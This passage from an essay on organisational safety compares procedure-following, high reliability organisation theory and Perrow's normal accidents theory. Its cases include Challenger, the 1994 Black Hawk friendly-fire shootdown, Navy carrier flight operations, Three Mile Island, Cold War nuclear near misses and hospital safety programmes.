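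Vaughan first picked out several decisions in the Challenger case that looked like rule violations, but she reports that they were "completely in accordance with NASA rules" (quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*). For example, the commission that investigated the accident took NASA's waivers to mean that managers had recklessly set requirements aside, but the waiver was itself a formal procedure. Discover's *Looking Back at the Challenger Disaster* quotes her as saying that staff believed it would be safe to fly if they "followed all the rules". Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* instead describes the normalised deviations as departures from safety protocols, and many people use the phrase in that sense.

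*Challenger* is therefore a problem for both of Dekker's models. NASA's staff followed procedure, as they should under the first model, and were reassured by having done so. But the engineers were also experts who kept revising their judgement in light of experience, much as in the second, and each time they accepted a little more damage. The formal review before each launch could not stop this, because the reviewers depended on information and analysis from the same project teams. After the accident, NASA rewrote many of its procedures and began recording every anomaly to track trends. In 2003 it lost *Columbia* to a piece of insulating foam, after years in which engineers had come to accept foam damage too.

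On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. Scott Snook, a US Army officer with a doctorate in organisational behaviour, studied the accident, in which practice had departed from written orders. He attributed it partly to "practical drift", which he defined as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure".

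Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, show that some of the departures were sensible. Written orders required fighters to sweep the no-fly zone before any other allied aircraft entered. The helicopters flew so often to a town just inside the zone that they had an official exception, but nobody told the fighter pilots. Inside the zone, the helicopters also stayed on the radio frequency meant for flights outside it. The commander of the operation later testified that staff had presented this to him as a safety measure, because the helicopters lacked the fighters' anti-jamming radios. Fighter pilots were under orders to switch off the anti-jamming mode when they talked to certain aircraft, but the Black Hawk helicopters were not on the list.

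The helicopters were also sending the wrong identification code for the zone, and the F-15 pilots got no valid reply when they checked it. The lead pilot then flew past to look. Extra fuel tanks made the Black Hawks resemble Iraq's Russian-built helicopters, and he had trained on photographs taken from the ground of Black Hawks without those tanks. He identified them as Iraqi and fired. Some of his own departures from procedure are harder to excuse, since he did not make a second pass or wait for approval from the officer responsible for the engagement. Dekker quotes Snook as saying that headquarters in Europe afterwards sent out rules "several inches thick".

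### Expertise or drift?

The helicopter crews and the airline mechanics both found that the written rule suited their work badly, settled on a better way and made it routine. Writers call this expertise when they study work that went well and drift when they study an accident. Snook seems to have noticed this problem, because he titled a section of his conclusions "On Practical Drift: Or Is It Sailing?"

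A label that depends on the outcome can't help a manager decide beforehand whether to allow a short cut. Asking who else relies on the rule is more useful. A parent may have a good reason to give the feverish child a dose an hour early, but if the note on the fridge still has the old time on it, the other parent may give the next dose too soon. A procedure lets other people know what to expect, as Degani and Wiener argued about pilots who have never met. The helicopter crews' routine was reasonable from their point of view, but it depended on knowledge that the fighter pilots did not have. By the same reasoning, a mechanic who improvises should worry most about misleading the mechanic on the next shift.

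### Rules that their users help to write

*Working to rule, or working safely?* (Hale and Borys, 2013) reviewed research published since 1986 on workplace safety rules and found the same division that Dekker had described. In one view, rules are fixed limits that experts impose from above, and violations are behaviour to suppress. In the other, skilled workers build and adjust rules locally.

In the second part of their study, Hale and Borys proposed a way to combine the two. The people who will follow a rule help to write it, then regularly discuss with their supervisors whether it still fits the work. The supervisors consult technical, safety and legal experts before the organisation changes it. Workers can then adapt the rule itself instead of privately departing from it, and everyone else has a written version they can trust. The Black Hawk case suggests that official approval is not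 enough, because the discussion of the helicopters' exception also needed to include the fighter pilots.

Hale and Borys proposed their scheme as something to be tested in the field, so in 2013 they had no evidence that it prevents accidents. Applying it would also take a lot of time in an organisation with thousands of rules. In *Regulatory Overload*, Hale, Borys and Adams (2011) cite research finding that the volume of rules at nuclear plants and on railways made the rules less effective. They recommend that, wherever possible, regulators specify the result they want and let companies choose the method.

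Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who has studied many industrial disasters, is warier of such freedom. In *Risk-management and rule-compliance* (2010), he argued that general instructions to manage risk offer very little guidance to those who make the final decisions, and that organisations should turn them into definite rules where they can. He supported this with cases that included the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery. An operator whose supervisor is pressing them to keep filling a tank can point to a written maximum level, but if the only instruction is to keep the risk reasonably low, they have to win an argument about what is reasonable. Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021), in *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, credit Hopkins with pointing out that rules are a barrier against constant pressure to do more and riskier work.

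This is a serious problem for the second model, because the person with the skill to adapt a procedure may not have the power to refuse a bad adaptation. But Havinga and colleagues, who spent three months at a water company and followed six of its repair crews, found that rules gave less protection than one might hope. The crews often stopped a job, usually by handing it to another crew with better equipment or more time, and saw this as finding the best way to finish it. They rarely stopped because a procedure told them to. If one crew could not comply with the procedure at a site, the next crew would probably face the same problem, so stopping seemed pointless. A rule protects workers better when they have another way to do the job.

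Experienced managers sometimes combine the two approaches. Jan Hayes studied operational managers facing situations that the rules had not foreseen. They drew on experience to set a "line in the sand", a limit for that situation. For example, a manager might decide at noon to shut the plant down if a repair is not finished by six. The manager has adapted to events, but has also made a rule that makes it harder to put off the shutdown as six o'clock approaches.

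In *Goal Conflicts, Classical Management and Constructivism* (2022), Boskeljon-Horst, De Boer and colleagues compared the two models in a working squadron of the Royal Netherlands Air Force. They interviewed 12 of its 55 members about what made their jobs difficult and how they coped. From the answers, they identified 33 situations in which goals such as safety, productivity and obeying the rules conflicted. In 22 of them, the squadron had developed its own routine. Some of these routines were harmless, such as a one-page form that replaced much of the paperwork for borrowing training ground, or a single file that linked all the procedures on a tablet computer. Twelve of the 22 broke a rule, regulation or guideline, and at least one broke a flight rule.

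The researchers judged that the routines improved productivity in 19 cases. Four routines made the work safer and four made it slightly riskier, and three of the riskier four broke a rule. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues concluded that organisations would do better to adopt the second model, either alone or together with the first. Their evidence is stronger for the combination than for the second model alone. Because they had chosen a squadron known for its ingenuity and asked its members about difficulties, they were bound to hear mostly about rules that got in the way, and little about rules that worked or improvisations that people had tried and abandoned. Dekker makes the same complaint about researchers who study only accidents.

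More worryingly, the researchers found only one routine that the squadron had tested for new risks, and only one that it had shared with other units. Seven of the twelve routines that broke a rule were invisible outside the squadron, so anyone elsewhere in the air force who relied on the written version could not know that practice had changed.

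## The case that some organisations achieve high reliability

The Dutch squadron was good at adapting its rules, but hardly anyone outside it knew what had changed. To be both flexible and safe, an organisation has to let people depart from the plan and make sure everyone affected finds out in time. In the 1980s, three researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, thought they had found a few organisations that managed this every day. Todd La Porte was a political scientist, Gene Rochlin worked on energy and public policy, and Karlene Roberts was an organisational psychologist. Their work led to the term high reliability organisation (HRO), meaning an organisation that runs hazardous, complex operations for long periods with very few serious accidents.

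### What the Berkeley group studied

Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that the Berkeley group began with catastrophes that seemed to have organisational causes, such as the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal. Perrow had just argued that accidents were to be expected in some complex systems. The group decided to study organisations that could easily have had a disaster but had not.

They chose the American air traffic control system, the Pacific Gas and Electric Company's electricity grid, and flight operations on the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers. (Roberts's later account names the company's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant instead of the grid.) According to Dekker, Zimmermann and Woods (2022), in *High-reliability organizations invest in resilience*, the researchers judged reliability in relative terms, for example by comparing collisions with the number of aircraft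 movements, and power cuts with hours of service.

The best-known results come from aircraft carriers. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, describe following two ships, the *Carl Vinson* and the *Enterprise*, under four captains, from training off California to the South China Sea. Roberts also watched the first sea trials of a third. The team spent long periods on board because, as Roberts explains, interviews and questionnaires are of little use to researchers who don't yet know what to ask. The sailors took many of their most unusual habits for granted and might never have mentioned them.

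The choice of cases is a serious weakness. Degani and Wiener complained that accident files leave out the flights that ended well. The Berkeley group had the opposite problem, because it studied only organisations with good records and so would not have found out if a badly run carrier had the same habits. Roberts concedes that most researchers on high reliability still choose cases by their results. The group's observations are therefore good evidence of how carriers worked, but weaker evidence of which habits kept them safe.

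### How a carrier keeps working

One senior officer told the researchers to imagine San Francisco Airport with a single short runway that rocks from side to side, where aircraft take off and land at the same time, at half the usual interval. Live bombs lie about, everything is wet with salt water and oil, and the staff are 20-year-olds, half of whom have never seen an aircraft close up.

These young sailors also don't stay long. Almost the whole crew changes about every forty months, and about half the officers leave each year. The crew retains its knowledge partly through chief petty officers, senior enlisted specialists who spend many years in one line of work and move between similar ships. Many officers have also served on other carriers, and because people come and go continually, the crew is never all new at once. Training is continuous too, and a typical lieutenant commander is simultaneously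 learning his present job, teaching his juniors and preparing for his next post.

Rochlin and colleagues thought that the turnover helped. Young officers arrive with new ideas, old chiefs defend the way things have always been done, and together they keep re-examining even the standard procedures. A settled crew might grow bored and careless. But the researchers also saw that an officer with a gift for some task may never do it at sea again, and that improvements often disappear before anyone else adopts them. Air traffic controllers changed jobs much less often and also had an excellent record, so reliability doesn't seem to require high turnover. The benefit may come from constant retraining, which the Navy might do less of if turnover didn't force it to.

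On the flight deck, even the lowest-ranked sailor has a duty to suspend flight operations immediately on seeing a danger, without asking a superior. Officers may later review and criticise the decision, but they don't penalise a sailor for being wrong, and they often publicly congratulate one who was right.

Suppose a sailor notices something that has a one in fifty chance of being a real danger. Forty-nine needless interruptions are worth accepting to save one aircraft and its crew. But a sailor who expects a reprimand for each false alarm will probably wait until he is sure, which may take too long on a flight deck. The Navy's rule removes most of his reason to wait. It is reasonable to infer from this that the rule improves safety, but Rochlin and colleagues give no figures for how often sailors used this authority or how often they were right.

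The freedom to stop operations seems at odds with a steep military hierarchy. The researchers had expected "a constant series of formal orders, salutes, and yes-sirs", and often found it, but not during flight operations. Officers from maintenance, weapons, aircraft handling and the squadrons plan the next day's flying by arguing with each other, in person and by telephone. Each resists demands that would endanger their own unit and presses demands on the others. They take the matter to a superior only if they deadlock, which is rare.

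Rank still matters, because it settles everyone's status and leaves people free to argue about the work. Officers also benefit when the ship does well, and the researchers rarely saw anyone withhold information to get ahead of a rival. When the pace rises, the people with the relevant experience make the decisions, and in quieter periods the normal chain of command resumes.

This arrangement would be dangerous if people didn't know what the others were doing. While an aircraft is landing, almost everyone involved is talking or listening on several channels. According to Roberts, the carriers used twenty different communication devices, from radios to telephones powered by the speaker's own voice. Outsiders hear meaningless chatter. Experienced sailors don't follow every word either, but they know how a correct landing sounds and react almost instantly to anything that doesn't fit.

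Listeners can notice a wrong step in someone else's job only if they know that job. The constant retraining and changes of post, which seem wasteful, give sailors that knowledge.

### A million settings

The arresting gear is the group's best example of how these habits work together. An aircraft landing on a carrier lowers a hook and catches one of four steel cables across the deck. Each cable is attached to an engine below deck that stops the aircraft, and sailors have to set the engine for the aircraft's weight. If they set it too heavy, the cable can pull the hook out of the aircraft, and if they set it too light, the aircraft may run off the end of the deck into the sea.

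For every landing, someone must identify the incoming aircraft and its speed and weight. Four teams in separate compartments then set the four engines by hand. Sailors also repeat the settings in the control tower and at the landing signal officer's position on the flight deck, and as many as a dozen people around the ship may be listening. A slip by one team affects only one cable. All four engines can be wrong together only if the mistake comes from the tower, which has several cross-checks of its own.

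In April 1987, while the researchers were on board, the *Enterprise* recorded its 250,000th arrested landing. Each landing required four settings, or about a million in total, and the ship had no record of an aircraft lost because of a wrong one. On the newer *Carl Vinson*, nobody could recall a reportable incident of any kind in the first 70,000 landings.

Rochlin and colleagues estimated that about one setting in a million is wrong, goes uncorrected and has serious consequences. They calculated this rate from the view of experienced officers and chiefs that six or seven such errors had occurred in the entire fleet in twenty years. The officers and chiefs could easily have forgotten a few cases, or never heard of them. The *Enterprise*'s clean record can't confirm the estimate, because even if the true rate were three in a million, a ship would have about a 5% chance of getting through a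 million settings without a serious error. Still, the performance would be impressive unless the estimate were wrong by a very large factor.

We also can't tell from the figure how much the listeners contributed. The Navy did not count a wrong setting as reportable if someone caught it in time, so nobody recorded it. Suppose the teams make a mistake once in 10,000 settings and the listeners catch 99 out of every 100 mistakes. One setting in a million then stays wrong. The result is the same if the teams make a mistake once in 500,000 settings and the listeners catch half of them.

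In the first case, the ship is safe mostly because of redundancy, which means having more than one person or device able to do a task or catch a fault. In the second, it is safe mostly because well-trained teams are doing a simple job, and the dozen listeners add little. Some wrong settings may also have gone unnoticed, because an aircraft catches only one cable and the settings of the other three don't affect it. The records don't show whether an organisation that wanted to copy the Navy should spend its money on the teams or on the listeners.

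### What sailors do have in writing

People have come to see the 1987 paper as evidence against written procedures because it describes so much improvisation. Dekker relied on it when he argued that some of the safest complex work happens "without procedures altogether".

He quoted Rochlin and colleagues accurately, but the context changes what the quotations mean. The one about there being "no books" refers to the years after 1946, when the Navy had to fit jets, angled decks and new landing systems into its existing routines. In another, they say that the way each job fits in with all the others is neither standardised across ships nor written down anywhere, but in the first half of the same sentence they say that the individual tasks are more or less standard on every ship.

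Rochlin and colleagues also state that norms, standard procedures and regulations "are necessary, but they are far from sufficient". The manuals describe single tasks in great detail. The researchers call the Navy's written guidelines for flying "the book of historical errors", because the guidelines rule out actions that have ended badly before but contain little on how to do the work well. One senior chief said of written guidance, "You have to know it, but it rarely helps when you really need it."

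High turnover may even make written procedures more valuable. Rochlin and colleagues found the carriers' procedures unusually robust, and thought this was one way the Navy had benefited from turnover. A sailor who joins a ship mid-deployment has to work with strangers immediately, like the two airline pilots who have never met.

Air traffic control is even further from Dekker's description. Rochlin and colleagues note that civil controllers deliberately stay far from the limits of what is possible, with fixed rules such as keeping aircraft five miles apart. Most situations require less separation than that. A controller who let two aircraft come within four miles of each other on a clear, quiet afternoon would probably not cause an accident, but would be using up the margin that protects everyone when conditions are worse. So one of the group's three model organisations relied heavily on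 rules that people are supposed to obey without weighing each case.

Part of Dekker's argument still holds. Nobody had written down how to run a whole flight deck, and probably no one in the Navy knew every task involved. The *Carl Vinson* tried to introduce a computer system that, to work as intended, needed an almost complete description of how the ship operated. The researchers judged in retrospect that this was nearly impossible without a large special effort to collect the information. On the carriers, then, written procedures covered the separate tasks, and sailors learned from each other how to fit the tasks together.

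### Weick and Sutcliffe's five principles

The psychologist Karl Weick joined the Berkeley researchers early on. He later worked with Kathleen Sutcliffe, a professor of organisational behaviour, to turn the findings into advice for managers. Their book *Managing the Unexpected* (2007) sets out five principles and applies them to a fire that got out of control.

On the evening of 4 May 2000, a crew at Cerro Grande in New Mexico lit a planned fire to clear dead wood and grass from 300 acres of a national monument. The fire burned more actively than they expected and had escaped by the next afternoon. Two days later, winds of up to 50 miles an hour drove it towards the town of Los Alamos. It destroyed 235 homes and caused about $1 billion of damage. The practices in the table come mainly from a short article by Weick and Sutcliffe, also called *Managing the Unexpected*.

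| Principle | A practice that follows from it | What happened at Cerro Grande |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Encourage people to report errors, and treat each one as a possible sign of weakness elsewhere | Four planned fires nearby had escaped in the previous two weeks, but the burn went ahead |
| Reluctance to simplify | Ask people with different backgrounds, and look for evidence against the first explanation | The man in charge rated the fire's difficulty on the wrong scale, which someone had posted online by mistake, and nobody revised the rating on the day |
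| Sensitivity to operations | Keep updating the picture of what is happening at the front line | A dispatcher would not release a fresh crew until the fire had officially escaped, although the crew needed help to stop it escaping |
| Commitment to resilience | Rotate people through different jobs, so that there is always someone able to take over | The remaining firefighters had worked for almost thirty hours before relief arrived |
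| Deference to expertise | Give the decision to the person who knows most about the problem, whatever their rank | At three in the morning, a temporary dispatcher chose to wait for a supervisor who came in at seven |

The first three principles are about noticing trouble early, and the last two are about containing it. Most are visible on the carriers, where the sailor who stops a landing is acting on the fifth and the dozen people listening to the settings are practising the third.

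The fire illustrates the principles well but is a poor test of them, because other planned fires may also have had tired crews, slow dispatchers and optimistic ratings, yet burned out within their planned limits. The official board of inquiry knew the outcome but still described the judgements at Cerro Grande as "not arbitrary, capricious, or unreasonable" given what people knew before the burn.

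Some of the principles are also hard to apply while events are unfolding. People who know they should defer to expertise, for example, still have to decide whose to trust, and how far. The dispatcher deferred too little to the man at the fire. But Weick and Sutcliffe suggest that others may have deferred too much to Paul Gleason, a celebrated firefighter who took charge on the Friday morning, and stopped watching closely because they assumed he would notice anything wrong.

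More awkwardly, the book lists wildland firefighting crews as high reliability organisations. Weick and Sutcliffe claim only that errors do not disable such organisations, not that errors never happen, and they say that the better ones rarely fail. This claim is modest, so a manager can't learn much from the label alone.

La Porte, one of the original three, warned in 1996 that the features the group had found were not ready for simple transfer to other organisations. According to Dekker and colleagues, he thought they might be necessary but not sufficient. Many organisations, including hospitals, tried to adopt them anyway. Roberts finds it "disconcerting" that the acronym HRO has become a marketing label.

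### What reliability costs

Nearly all of this takes spare capacity, extra people or more training. For one unit to take over another's work in an emergency, both have to run below capacity on ordinary days. Sailors who stand in for each other have to train for jobs they may never do. In the compartment from which officers direct the ship in combat, the researchers found a number of people "just watching", keeping track of each other's work, whom an efficiency expert might well remove. Space on board is tight, so the Navy can't simply add staff. It relies largely on people who have other duties but can step in, which takes still more training.

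Crews also need long training at sea before a deployment. They spend many weeks learning to handle individual aircraft on the deck, and many more working up to the crowded conditions of real operations. On one carrier the researchers followed, the Navy had cut preparation by two weeks to save money, so the crew had to finish training during a demanding mid-ocean exercise. They completed it, but the referees had to adjust how they assessed the ship. Rochlin and colleagues judged that the risks to people and equipment were "visibly higher", and the officers and crew were openly unhappy with their own performance, which continued to damage morale.

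This is only one ship, it had no accident, and nobody measured the added risk, so the case can't show how much two weeks of training improves safety. But it does show how such a saving can look harmless. The Navy saved the money, the ship sailed and nobody died, so an accountant who saw only those facts might reasonably propose cutting three weeks next time.

Rochlin and colleagues worried that the Navy would be slow to object, describing it as a "can-do" organisation that is reluctant to admit it isn't ready until the situation is already serious. They also suspected that a difficult exercise, which combined two that were usually separate, had contributed to an accident in which the *Enterprise*, one of the two main ships they studied, ran aground off San Diego. The ship was evidently less reliable at navigation than at landing aircraft, which it did very reliably. Its navigation bridge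 was more formal than its flight deck, and Roberts thought the bridge would benefit from a rule about stopping like the flight deck's.

Forty years later, similar pressures contributed to much larger losses. In December 2025 the Navy published its investigations into four incidents involving the carrier *Harry S. Truman* and its escorts during a deployment from September 2024 to May 2025 (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations*, 2025). The *Truman* had lost three fighter jets and collided with a merchant ship. *Is carrier Wi-Fi distracting sailors?* (Seck, 2025) reports that the investigators' explanations included fatigue, the stress of intense combat operations, too few sailors, and units that cared more about getting the job done than about whether people were competent to do it. The Navy had shot down one of the jets itself, an error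 that *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) traces partly to a long pattern of rushed training.

Another of the jets was lost in the Red Sea on 6 May 2025, when a cable in the arresting gear broke as the aircraft was landing. The crew ejected with minor injuries. The investigators blamed poor maintenance. The admiral who had commanded the strike group wrote that leaders at all levels had been "complicit" in letting the gear deteriorate, according to SRN News' *Takeaways from the Navy's investigations into 4 mishaps during Houthi campaign*. The investigation also found that maintenance staff had struggled to keep up their work alongside operations, and that several people named the pace of operations as one of their biggest difficulties.

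The *Truman*'s losses show a limit to the safeguards on the flight deck, though they don't refute the Berkeley group, which had warned what would happen if the Navy economised on people and preparation. A dozen people listening for a wrong setting won't notice a problem when the setting is right but the equipment is badly maintained. The duty to stop a landing isn't much help against a decline that takes months, because the gear looks much the same from one day to the next. Somebody senior has to say that the ship needs more sailors or a slower schedule, and neither the 1987 study nor the investigations describe a rule that protects an officer who says so and turns out to be wrong.

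## The case that some accidents cannot be organised away

The Navy could in principle have prevented the *Truman*'s losses with more sailors, better maintenance and a slower schedule. Perrow was interested in the accidents that would still happen after an organisation had fixed all such problems. *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of his 1979 position paper on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania.

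### Four small failures at Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the main pumps feeding water to the plant's steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but somebody had left two valves closed after maintenance, so no water got through. The water cooling the reactor grew hotter, its pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to let some of it out. The relief valve should then have closed, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had shut. But the light was wired to go out when the electrical command to close was sent, whether or not the valve had moved.

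Water escaped from the reactor for more than two hours. The operators had no gauge for the water level in the core. The nearest substitute was the level in a tank connected to the reactor, which was rising because pockets of steam elsewhere were pushing water into it. The operators had learned in training never to let the tank fill, so they cut back the emergency pumps that were keeping the core covered. According to Perrow's encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*, over half of the core melted, and the rest might have melted too if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not seen what was wrong.

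Perrow counted four failures and thought the operators could easily have handled any one of them if it had occurred alone. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Officials blamed the operators for cutting back the water, but the operators had followed their training, and the plant's designers had not imagined that steam could make the readings so misleading. Perrow wrote that "the system caused the accident, not the operators" (quoted in *High reliability organizations*, 2019).

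The accident was less of a surprise than this suggests. Eighteen months earlier, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, the same kind of valve had stuck open and the operators had also cut back the emergency water. That reactor was running at low power, and they found the open valve in about twenty minutes. The same company had built both reactors, and one of its engineers urged it to warn other plants, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island. Andrew Hopkins, who prefers definite rules to general advice about risk, argued in 2001 that Three Mile Island was therefore not a normal accident. If the company had been preoccupied with failure, as Weick and Sutcliffe recommend, it might have prevented the accident by writing to the other plants.

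### Complexity and coupling

Perrow's theory doesn't depend on that one case. He held that nothing people build or run is perfect, so every large system has some small faults. Whether those faults combine to cause a disaster depends on how the system's parts interact and how tightly they are coupled.

In a linear system, parts affect each other in the expected order. If a machine halfway along an assembly line breaks, the people further down run out of work, and everyone can see why. In a complex system, one part may affect others that seem unrelated to it. A chemical plant may use waste heat from a later stage to warm an earlier one, so a fault in the later stage can first show up as a strange temperature in the earlier one.

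Tight coupling means that one step follows another so quickly or rigidly that there is little time or slack to recover. A dam has almost no slack once it starts to fail, while a university has plenty, because it can find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision next term.

Combining the two gives four kinds of system. The table shows an example of each from Perrow's chart and the form of control that suits it.

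| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | A dam. Central control works, because engineers can foresee most failures and plan the response. | A nuclear plant. It needs central control for speed and local discretion for understanding. |
| **Loose coupling** | An assembly line. Either form works. | A university. Local discretion works, because there is time to put mistakes right. |

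A nuclear plant is the difficult case because it needs both drilled responses and freedom to improvise. When trouble spreads in seconds, operators can't hold a discussion, so somebody has to decide the response in advance and drill everyone in it. But if several small faults have combined in a way nobody foresaw, the planned response may be wrong. Only the people close to the equipment can find that out, and they need to be able to investigate and try things. The operators at Three Mile Island gave the drilled response, and it uncovered the core. But if every operator had been free to improvise, some would have made an ordinary fault worse.

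Perrow doubted that any organisation could be both fully centralised and fully decentralised, and he found that those running risky systems usually favoured central control. He therefore expected complex, tightly coupled systems to have accidents that no training or management could prevent. He called these normal accidents because they are built into the system, though he accepted that they are rare. He thought society should abandon, shrink or redesign any system in which such an accident could kill hundreds of people at once. For example, he saw no engineering reason to keep pools of spent fuel on top of reactors, where one failure can lead to another.

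### Do aircraft carriers refute Perrow?

The Berkeley researchers seemed to have found organisations that did what Perrow thought nearly impossible. An aircraft carrier's crew, for example, moves between central and local control as the pace of work changes.

In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) reply that aircraft carriers and air traffic control are not tightly coupled. A sailor can safely stop a landing because the pilot can go round again or divert to another airfield. Controllers keep aircraft miles apart, which leaves time to correct mistakes. Reactor operators have no equivalent, because the fuel keeps producing heat for days after shutdown. Dulac and colleagues also quote the Berkeley group's own statement that people in these organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing", which the operators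 at Three Mile Island did not.

If Dulac and colleagues are right, the carriers' record is no evidence against Perrow's theory. It may even support it, because the record comes from systems that people had deliberately given some slack. Perrow wrote that separation rules had loosened the coupling of air traffic control.

Dulac and colleagues nevertheless think Perrow was too pessimistic and considered only one engineering remedy, adding backups and safety devices. These do add complexity. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that had been fitted inside the Fermi reactor in Michigan as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But engineers can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, remove unnecessary connections between parts, or limit the damage without knowing its cause. A shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without listing every way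 the ship might sink. The symptom-based procedures that nuclear plants adopted after 1979 follow similar reasoning.

This criticism is a little unfair to Perrow, who recommended such redesigns himself. He and his critics disagree more about whether the owners will pay for them. Companies often choose complex and tightly coupled designs because they are more efficient, and he noted that the American power industry had preferred "race horse" reactors to a Canadian design that was reportedly safer and more forgiving.

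Perrow's theory also doesn't cover some of the most famous disasters. In *Accidents, Normal*, he says that the *Challenger* explosion, the Bhopal gas leak, the Chernobyl reactor explosion and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill were all avoidable, because designers, managers and workers had made large mistakes. He thought such accidents were vastly more common than inevitable ones. Some of his forecasts were too gloomy. Around 2000, he expected the growth of air travel to guarantee a catastrophic accident every month. Traffic grew enormously, but fatal crashes became rarer, and in 2017 nobody died in the crash of a commercial passenger jet.

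### Sagan and the nuclear arsenal

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, tested the two sets of ideas against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose a case that appeared to favour the optimists. The armed forces had money, discipline and strong reasons to put safety first, and in almost fifty years they had never had an accidental nuclear explosion or started a war by mistake. Sagan examined the records to find out whether this was because of good organisation or luck.

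One of his cases began on the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. A guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm wrongly, so it sounded the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots knew there would be no drills during the crisis and assumed that war had begun. They were already moving down the runway when an officer who had learned of the mistake drove out and signalled to them to stop.

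Three days later, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida, near Tampa. They had been running a test tape of such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon, and they confused the two. The office that normally told them about satellites had taken on other work for the crisis, and the radars that might have contradicted the report were not operating. Officers at headquarters learned that the report was false when the predicted time of impact came and nothing exploded.

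Both incidents fit Perrow's description well. The miswired alarm was harmless until somebody sounded the alarm at another base. No safety inspector would have thought to test for the combination of a satellite, a training tape and a reassigned office.

Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better than the rival theory. According to Perrow's summary of the findings, training was often ineffective, the organisations frequently failed to learn from accidents, and some of the lessons they did draw made things worse. Sagan attributed much of this to the interests of the groups involved. An officer who reported a near miss could be blamed for it, and a command that admitted to one risked its reputation and budget. Some failures therefore never reached the people who could have acted on them, and others were recorded as proof that the safeguards worked.

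That last habit is hard to condemn outright, because someone did catch the error in both cases. A supporter of the Berkeley group could count Volk Field as a successful recovery, but it depended on a man in a car reaching the runway in time, which planners could not sensibly rely on again. The officers at Moorestown could wait to see whether there was an explosion only because the false missile appeared to be minutes from landing. A longer warning would have allowed more time both to check and to retaliate.

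Perrow made a similar point about chemical plants. After the Bhopal leak killed thousands of people, the US government calculated that American plants had had 17 releases in twenty years with the same catastrophic potential. None caused a comparable disaster, because the wind, the time of day or the distance to the nearest houses was different. A company that judged its safety by the number of deaths would have learned nothing from these releases.

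### La Porte's reply

Todd La Porte replied to Sagan in a 1994 article, "A Strawman Speaks Up". He objected that the Berkeley group had never proposed a theory that good management can prevent accidents. He said the group had described how a few organisations kept failures very rare, and that Sagan had turned this into an optimistic theory to set against Perrow's.

The record supports La Porte. Rochlin and colleagues grant at the outset of their 1987 carrier study that the idea of normal accidents appears "as well grounded in experience as in theory". But the stronger version of high reliability theory had more influence. *Why Do Errors Happen?*, a chapter of *To Err Is Human*, told American hospitals that, according to the theory, "accidents can be prevented through good organizational design and management". This encouraged hospital managers to try something that one of the theory's founders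 said he had never promised.

Critics have also complained that neither side says what evidence would prove it wrong. As *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out, an accident-free record cannot rule out a future accident. Suppose a type of reactor melts down once in 10,000 years of operation. A country with 100 of them has about a two in three chance of getting through forty years without a meltdown, so a clean record of that length would be weak evidence that meltdowns had been ruled out. An accident may not settle the matter either, because investigators who know the outcome can nearly always find a mistake. One side will then call the accident preventable, while the other calls the mistake a symptom of the system. In an exchange with Shrivastava, Sonpar and Pazzaglia (2009), in *Reconciliation can lead to better application*, Perrow repeated that normal accidents are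 inevitable whether or not an organisation follows high reliability practices.

The other side has the same problem. Dulac and colleagues quote Karlene Roberts's test, which counts an organisation as highly reliable if it could have had a catastrophe tens of thousands of times and did not. They object that almost any hazardous business still operating would pass. If one later has a disaster, its admirers can say it had already stopped being highly reliable. Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, observes that the arguments in this and related disputes have been "remarkably stable over the years".

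More modest versions of both ideas can be tested. If Perrow is right, complex and tightly coupled plants should have more accidents than simpler plants in the same industry. He cites a study of chemical plants by Wolf and Berniker that found support for this. An ordinary organisation that adopts the habits of a reliable one should do less harm than before, if the Berkeley group's admirers are right. Hospitals have tried this more often than any other organisations. Perrow's theory doesn't predict that their attempts will fail, because he thought most accidents were preventable.

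### What happened when hospitals adopted the principles

In 2019 the US Department of Veterans Affairs' Evidence Synthesis Program searched for studies of hospitals that had adopted the five HRO principles. It found seven studies that reported results, mostly from children's hospitals. The hospitals typically trained staff to prevent errors, coached managers, held short daily safety meetings and investigated accidents more thoroughly.

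The most ambitious programmes reported large falls in serious safety events, or cases of serious harm caused by a departure from good practice. These events fell by 55% in two years at a group of eight children's hospitals in Ohio, by 83% in two years at Nationwide Children's Hospital, and by 67% in four years at Cincinnati Children's. Genesis Health System reported none after nine years.

These four results are less independent than they look, because Nationwide and Cincinnati both belong to the Ohio group and all four programmes hired the same consulting firm. None of the seven studies had a control group of similar hospitals without the programme over the same period. Many hospitals were introducing electronic records in those years, which may also have prevented errors. The VA reviewers rated the strength of the evidence as low.

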